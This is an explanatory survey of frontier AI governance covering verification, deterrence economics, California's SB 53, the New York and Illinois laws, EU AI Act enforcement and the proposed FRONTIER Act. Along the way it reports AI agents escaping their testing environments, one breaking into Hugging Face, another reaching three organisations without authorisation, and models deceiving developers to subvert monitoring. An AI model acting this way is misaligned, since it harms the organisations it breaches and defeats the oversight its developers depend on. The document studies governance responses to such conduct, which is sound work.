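# Governing frontier AI: verification, standards, institutions and the open research questions

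## What AI governance research studies, and why it centres on verification, standards and institutions

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements, company rules and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers from political science, law, economics and computer science study which rules for the most capable systems would work, how to check whether developers follow them, and who should enforce them. They focus on the institutions and incentives that affect developers, while researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety study how to build systems that behave as intended.

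Most AI governance research is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A developer makes such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The processing power used to train and run models is called compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs.

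Governance might reduce harms as different as loss of control and labour disruption. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small instance in which an AI system got out of its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. tomsmilton cites the episode in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* as an example of what developers now worry about. Labour disruption is the loss of jobs, pay or entry-level openings because AI does work that people did. A system that works exactly as its maker intended can cause it.

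AI developers have reasons to avoid disasters, but weaker ones than everyone else has. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the dangers of advanced AI as negative externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that releases a model three months early keeps the revenue but shares the risk with the rest of the world. Competition adds to the problem because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both said publicly that they would like a slower pace. Hassabis said this would take coordination. Amodei said that rival countries are building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them is very hard to get.

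### What a rule needs in order to work

A rule that no developer may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without a licence needs a standard, verification and an institution. A standard is a written criterion for judging a model or a developer's conduct, in this case the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold. Verification is a way of checking what the developer did without relying on the developer's word. The institution must be able to act on the result. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find much the same parts in agreements between states: the commitments, a body that enforces them, settles disputes and punishes breaches, and the technical means of checking, such as chip tracking and on-site inspections.

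If a rule forbade "dangerously large" training runs without a standard defining them, each developer would decide for itself what counts as dangerous, and even an inspector with full access to a data centre could not tell whether a given run broke the rule. A precise standard can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of high-end chips to China by their technical specifications. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the limits, could still perform complex AI tasks, and sold very well in China until the US government revised the controls a year later. The 10²⁷ threshold has a similar weakness, because it counts arithmetic operations and better training methods may reach the same ability with fewer of them.

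If the figure is restored but verification is removed, a developer that has used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP can report 0.9 × 10²⁷, and its competitors, who know this, have reason to do the same. Honest developers also suffer, because they cannot prove their honesty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly, as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and applies it to training runs, safety tests and the amount of compute in use. Without verification, states may never agree to a rule in the first place. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply.

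Finally, if the inspector has a clear figure and reliable records but no institution behind them, the inspector can find the oversized run and publish the finding, but no agency can fine the developer, withhold the model from the market or shut down the data centre. The developer still has its model. Something similar already happens with safety measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. This view carries some weight because the document's purpose is to argue for more technical research.

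Verification, standards and institutions also constrain one another. Inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP far more easily than they can measure a model's ability to deceive its overseers, which helps explain why proposed international agreements rely so heavily on hardware.

### When cheating pays

How good does verification have to be? The usual starting point is a condition from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker developed in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment*. A party complies when

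G < p × L

where G is its gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and L the loss it suffers if caught. Let the gain be 10 and the loss 50, in any unit. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss is 5, and cheating pays. At 30% the expected loss is 15, and it does not. The break-even point is 10 divided by 50, so detection must exceed 20%. The loss has to include everything that detection costs the cheater, including the gain itself if the authorities can take it back.

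In principle, a regulator can raise either p or L. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the condition to firms that hold personal data, puts detection ahead of the size of the penalty, even though heavier fines seem cheaper because they don't require more inspectors. One reason is algebraic. A firm that regulators catch pays a fine and also suffers other losses, and a higher chance of detection raises the expected cost of both, while a higher fine raises only the expected cost of the fine.

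The same work uses a simple model to calculate p. An auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any one defective control is therefore 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three yearly audits it rises to 1 − 0.68³, about 69%. A single audit would deter the cheater with a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, but inspecting only four controls would lower the chance to 16%, which is too low to deter them. The three-year figure is useful only if a penalty in the third year still hurts and somebody can still undo the harm.

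That proviso matters a great deal for frontier AI. If the gain is 60 and the loss 50, even certain detection would not deter a violation. A state or company that expects a decisive lead from its next model may see the choice this way, because there is a limit to what anyone can take from it afterwards. The condition also leaves out several other things. At the 20% threshold, four in five violations would escape notice if they took place. A tax authority can tolerate that, but it is much more worrying where a single violation could do irreversible damage, because deterrence then has to work every time.

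According to the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence also requires red lines that are clear, communicated and open to monitoring; an enforcer able and willing to carry out its threat; and a target that weighs advantages and disadvantages as the enforcer expects. The formula assumes that all these conditions hold. It also does nothing to prevent a developer that follows every rule in good faith from losing control of a system.

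Time and the cost of monitoring are also missing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds both in an economic model of two countries that agree to pause frontier development. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme would have more compute every month, and by month 24 the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months. This leaves the other side less time to respond to a breach, so deterring one takes more monitoring. The agreement can hold only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the worked example, this remains true through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it means the agreement cannot hold even at the start. These dates are not reliable forecasts, because they rest on assumed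 national payoffs and an illustrative calibration. The mechanism applies more generally, so a level of monitoring that deters cheating when a pause begins may not deter it two years later.

### How the research agenda formed

Dafoe's *AI Governance*, published in August 2018 by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the field its first broad agenda. Dafoe described scholarly attention to the subject at the time as "negligible". The agenda divides the field into three clusters. The technical landscape covers how fast AI might progress, what inputs it needs and how hard it is to make safe. AI politics covers the dealings of firms, governments and publics, from domestic inequality to international arms races. Ideal governance, which Dafoe judged the least developed, covers the arrangements people would want if they could cooperate.

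Dafoe conjectured that rivals in an AI arms race would cooperate more readily if they agreed on what counts as compliance, could verify it easily and quickly, and had a long "breakout time" in which to respond to cheating. He thought AI less promising in these respects than other domains, but hoped that technical work could improve verification and lengthen the breakout time. He then described four possible international bodies of increasing strength. The weakest would set safety standards, and he considered it almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The second, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions. The third would be able to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, like the Atomic Development Authority that American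 planners proposed for nuclear materials in the 1940s, which was never created.

Engineers joined in soon afterwards. The verification company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, dates the start of the verification field to a 2020 paper that appeared a month before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. In that paper, researchers from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable. *Advanced AI governance*, a broad survey of the literature, found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete policy proposals.

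In 2024 Reuel and colleagues laid out the technical side of the field as a grid. Its columns are what governance can act on: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of a system in the real world). Its rows are what a regulator or outside researcher needs to be able to do. Each cell holds open problems, and the table shows a selection of them.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
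|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Identify problematic training data | Classify workloads | Make evaluations reliable | Evaluate effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Provide researchers with compute | Give third parties access to models | Give access to user logs |
| Verification | Verify what data a model was trained on | Verify chip location and workloads | Verify properties of a model | Make audits verifiable |
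| Security | Prevent extraction of training data | Build tamper-proof hardware | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on a system in use |

Two further rows run across all the columns: turning goals into workable requirements, and monitoring how the AI industry develops.

The grid's cell for assessing compute gives an example of such a problem. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain size. Checking those reports requires a way to tell whether a data centre is training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. Data-centre operators already collect much high-level data about their customers' workloads. Nobody knew whether such data would be enough to classify the workloads reliably without exposing customers' secrets, or whether the method would still work if a customer added noise to the signals or split a job among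 several providers. Reuel and colleagues point out that solving every problem in the grid would still not settle how to govern AI. Some of the aims conflict, such as wide access to models and tight security around them, and hardware that monitors large developers could also be used to spy on individuals. They also left company processes out of the grid because the difficulties there are mostly not technical.

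The *Singapore Consensus*, the most recent of these agendas, came out of a meeting in May 2026. Its 2025 predecessor had three areas of research: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, on the ground that growing numbers of incidents show prevention alone to be insufficient. On loss of control, its priorities include:

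- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems
- clear red lines for abilities and tendencies that undermine human control
- means for outside authorities to know about powerful systems that a developer uses only internally.

Several needs recur in every policy area of the *Singapore Consensus*, including agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for third-party testing, shared incident reports, and hardware that lets a company or state prove it is honouring a commitment without revealing its secrets. These needs mostly concern standards and verification. Who should have the power to act is a question for AI policy research, which the contributors placed outside their scope. They also use "verification" as engineers do, to mean checking that a system meets its specification, whereas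 in governance it usually means checking whether a party has kept its commitments.

### Who does the work

The researchers work in universities, think tanks, AI companies and national AI institutes (government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test frontier models). Even well-known centres are small. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe wrote his agenda, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Another 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. The emphasis of the work has shifted, as the *Research* page of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley shows. In the first half of 2024 the team mostly wrote comments on US government consultations. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, and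 in June 2026 it published engineering papers on topics such as detecting hidden training runs from chip signals.

Verification engineering is a very small part of AI governance research. In August 2026 tomsmilton estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time, on fewer than a dozen projects, and that less than £15 million had been spent to date on research aimed at international coordination. The author runs Amodo and is asking the British government for investment, so has an interest in presenting the field as neglected. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop in Berkeley with about 40 participants, also comes from inside the field. It describes the field as "still tiny" and short of both talent and money, and reports that a community working on treaty verification is essentially nonexistent in mainland China. More people are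 interested in verification than work on it full time. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records over 100 researchers and engineers at a meeting in May on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Research on AI's effects on jobs developed separately, in economics. Dafoe gave job displacement a short section in 2018, drawing largely on economists' work. The grid of technical problems has no row or column for employment, and the *Singapore Consensus* covers AI agents in the economy, but its focus there is their reliability and security. GovAI has a workstream on the economics of AI, and in 2025 its researchers studied how the US Department of Labor could better measure AI's effects on work. The separation is understandable,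 because an employer who replaces staff with software usually breaks no agreement and conceals nothing, so inspectors have little to find, and the likely remedies are taxes, benefits and training.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what governments should do. Some think governments know too little to write good rules and should first make developers disclose what they are building and how they test it. Others want binding standards now, with outside examiners to check compliance. Advocates of a slowdown or cap on frontier development think neither measure is enough given the danger. Those most wary of new regulation would rely on voluntary commitments, existing law and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can help answer: whether rivals can verify each other's compliance with limits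 on AI development, what an outside auditor can establish about a developer, whether anyone can write standards for abilities that are hard to measure, who should set and enforce the rules, whether such measures would lower the risk of losing control of AI, and what governance can do for people who lose their work to AI.

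## The view that disclosure should come first

People who would start with disclosure argue that governments know too little about frontier AI. The companies that build frontier models hold much of the relevant expertise, and the models change faster than legislatures can amend a law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the result as an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but they may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. The American government took a year to correct its 2022 chip controls, which shows the danger of acting early on a small scale.

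On this view, the first law should require companies to produce evidence, because evidence is useful whatever it shows. If frontier models prove less dangerous than people fear, the state will have imposed some paperwork on a few rich companies. If they prove more dangerous, it will have records to base stricter rules on and officials who know how to read them. Meanwhile, companies can change their methods as the science improves. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly favours starting with compulsory transparency, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

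Supporters also make a political argument, which is that disclosure laws can be enacted where stricter ones fail. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design and document their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The legislature then passed SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "very light-touch approach". New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Supporters can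 fairly point out that SB 1047 produced no evidence because it never took effect.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

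The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

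A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics:

- use of national, international and industry standards
- capability thresholds, and how it tests whether a model has crossed one
- safeguards that follow from the test results
- review of tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- use of outside assessors
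- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around its overseers.

The law sets no minimum for any of these. A developer decides where a threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it, and the state can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

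When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller companies, the report contains little more than the release date, intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months.

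Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside the definition. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

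Developers may not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming must rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

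Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Under the deterrence condition G < p × L, a single maximum fine deters only violations worth less than $1 million to the company, even if detection is certain. The law therefore depends heavily on other consequences of exposure, such as lost reputation, further lawsuits and stricter rules.

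### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. Amendments agreed alongside the signing brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The three laws share a basic design, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out the main differences.

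| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filings with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |

Illinois departs furthest from pure disclosure. Its law is the first to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, although the state does not license the auditors. New York's law lets the state make further rules, and this power could matter more than the higher fines if officials use it to tell companies how specific a framework must be. All of this depends on Congress leaving the state laws in place, and a 2026 federal draft bill would override them.

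### What companies published in the first year

The frameworks were weak when California's law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as large as pausing development. Older industries had decades to develop the practices behind these criteria, so the low scores partly reflect how young the AI field is. The vague wording is a more serious problem because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word.

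The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Disclosures under a separate California law on training data varied just as much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted a short document with high-level descriptions, while Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law.

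Companies also rewrote their promises, often without telling readers what had changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of 12 developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each material change. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 (36%), named only the general kind of commitment affected for another 134, and omitted the remaining 118.

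Zhu also found that, across 12 revisions and excluding new commitments, 75% of material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

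SB 53's duty to justify changes had no visible effect on whether companies clearly identified them. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the duty failed, and language models did much of the coding, with Zhu as the only human coder. When other models recoded a sample, the main figures changed by only a few percentage points. The explanation is probably that the law requires a justification, which a company can give at length without listing what it removed. Anthropic did this with its largest revision, although it had published marked-up copies of most of the others.

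The public has seen little of what companies report in confidence, since the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. One lawsuit suggests how much may be missing. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the state learned of about three times as many incidents by questioning the company as the company had chosen to publish.

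### Choices California has yet to make

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as unfinished and list three early choices that will shape it: which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They think the law still needs strengthening, but they are not hostile outsiders. One has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services.

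By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations helps a company tell in advance. But it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and, like any compute threshold, it can miss a smaller model that is just as capable.

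The statute requires a company to publish any "material modification" but does not define the term. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If officials require incident reports for every malfunction, they may miss the few that matter, but if they require them only after someone is injured, they will learn of the problem too late. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, to build up its capacity to evaluate models, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

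### Developers choose the criteria that bind them

The main objection to SB 53 is that it lets each company set its own standards and judge whether it has met them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law yields "disclosure of intent", whereas catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

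The first public accusation under the law supports this. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. It is hard to show that a company broke its own rule if the company can wait until a product's release to explain what the rule means.

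Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. If the law had already had this effect, weakened commitments should have become more common after January 2026. In Zhu's data, their share instead fell from 78% to 72%. This doesn't support the worry, but there were too few revisions to rule it out.

Defenders of disclosure reply that others can compare a published framework with its rivals, even if the developer chose its terms. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 54% on the scale used by Stelling and colleagues, three times the median. At least one developer has already committed to each of those practices, so the others will struggle to call them impractical.

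The state can also enforce a published framework, because SB 53 forbids large developers from breaking their frameworks or misleading the public about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, since the written record would count against them if a claim later proved false. It concedes that a developer could still understate its risks if nobody outside can check. A written record makes the consequences of a false claim worse if it is discovered, but does much less to make discovery likely. California has begun to add enforcement staff, and Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

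Finally, supporters of this view reply that legislators can tighten a disclosure law once they see where it fails. Zhu proposes a modest step of this kind, which would require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Some companies now favour going further too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, wanted the law to do more, though one expert suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors.

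California moved towards a much larger change on 18 November 2026. Under the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, which suggests that these incidents changed the state's position at least as much as the documents produced under SB 53.

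## The view that binding standards and outside examination are needed

With its November proposals, California moved towards a second view, that outside parties should decide what counts as safe enough and check whether developers meet that standard. Its supporters agree that disclosure is useful but do not think a company should judge whether its own safety measures are adequate.

In some other industries where mistakes kill or ruin people, governments do not leave that judgement to the company. An aircraft manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner until an aviation authority certifies the design. A drug company must persuade a medicines regulator that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Bank supervisors read a bank's internal files, question its assumptions about future losses and can order it to hold more capital. Passengers, patients and depositors cannot make these checks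 themselves, and the company earns more if it judges its own work leniently.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that aviation authorities learned what to demand from decades of accidents, and that nobody has such a record for frontier AI. This is a good argument against detailed numerical standards but a weaker one against outside examination, since bank examiners rely heavily on judgement and supervise banks whose business keeps changing.

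Supporters also doubt that companies would be free of government control without binding rules. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserts that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A company facing such blocks may prefer a published standard, even a strict one.

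The European Union has such a law in force, the US Congress has a bill before it, and ARI wants government itself to examine developers. None of these designs requires official approval before each release, so they are closer to bank supervision than to the approval of medicines.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to test every model on 50 hacking tasks and add safeguards to any model that completes at least 40. A new model completes 35, and the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor checking compliance finds that the company ran all 50 tasks and counted the results honestly, so the company passes.

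Someone judging adequacy asks why the capability threshold is 40 tasks, and whether a model that completes 35 could already help a criminal break into a hospital's network. They also ask whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether the safeguards would stop an attacker. The same company could fail this examination even if it had kept all its promises.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance and judging adequacy to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound. In ARI's view, a government may delegate compliance checks, which are technical findings against a fixed text, but must judge adequacy itself because that is a matter of public policy.

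Passing a compliance audit can therefore mean very little, since even the company with the weakest framework in Stelling and colleagues' comparison could have passed one. A law that required only compliance audits would strengthen companies' incentive to promise less.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model does not present such risks. The Commission can accept that argument, and can also designate a model below the threshold.

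According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in SB 53. In Europe, a company whose safeguards are too weak can break the law even if it describes them accurately and applies them faithfully.

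The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it or show in some other way that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
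- loss of control
- cyberattacks, including help that makes them easier or larger
- harmful manipulation, in which a model is a tool for distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. For each of the four, they define measurable tiers of capability and the safeguards each tier requires. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They send the framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

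Under the Code, the developer still drafts its own tiers, much as it would in California, but European officials can decide that the tiers are wrong. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to act on such decisions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers that released a model before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to make it comply.

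The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Under the condition G < p × L, a 10% chance of detection would deter violations worth up to €60 million to that company, even if the fine were its only loss. California's maximum of $1 million would deter violations worth up to $100,000 at the same chance of detection.

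### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their special duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

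The summer's incidents gave the requests a more specific purpose. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that AI companies should get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face break-in, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

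Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and about outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. A provider that ignores an AI Office request, or answers it inaccurately, risks a fine for that alone. Under a pure disclosure law, officials would have had much less power to demand better documents.

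The same cases exposed a gap in the Act. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts a test that went wrong outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption would matter less if the model was already on sale when it escaped, but it could matter a great deal for loss of control, since a developer may run its most capable models internally for months before selling them.

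By early December 2026, enforcement had publicly gone no further than information requests, and Nemko stresses that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if they fail. It is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit responsible at 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure of 40 working on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can bring in independent experts to carry out evaluations, which would ease the shortage, but its own staff must still interpret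 the results.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

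| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
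| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organisation to judge adequacy |

The bottom tiers resemble state law but are stricter in places. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights count as critical safety incidents whether or not anyone is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. Fines reach $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The Department of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

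The top tier is the bill's main innovation. An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. To get a licence, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The developer must then give the organisation access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those for models that the developer uses only internally.

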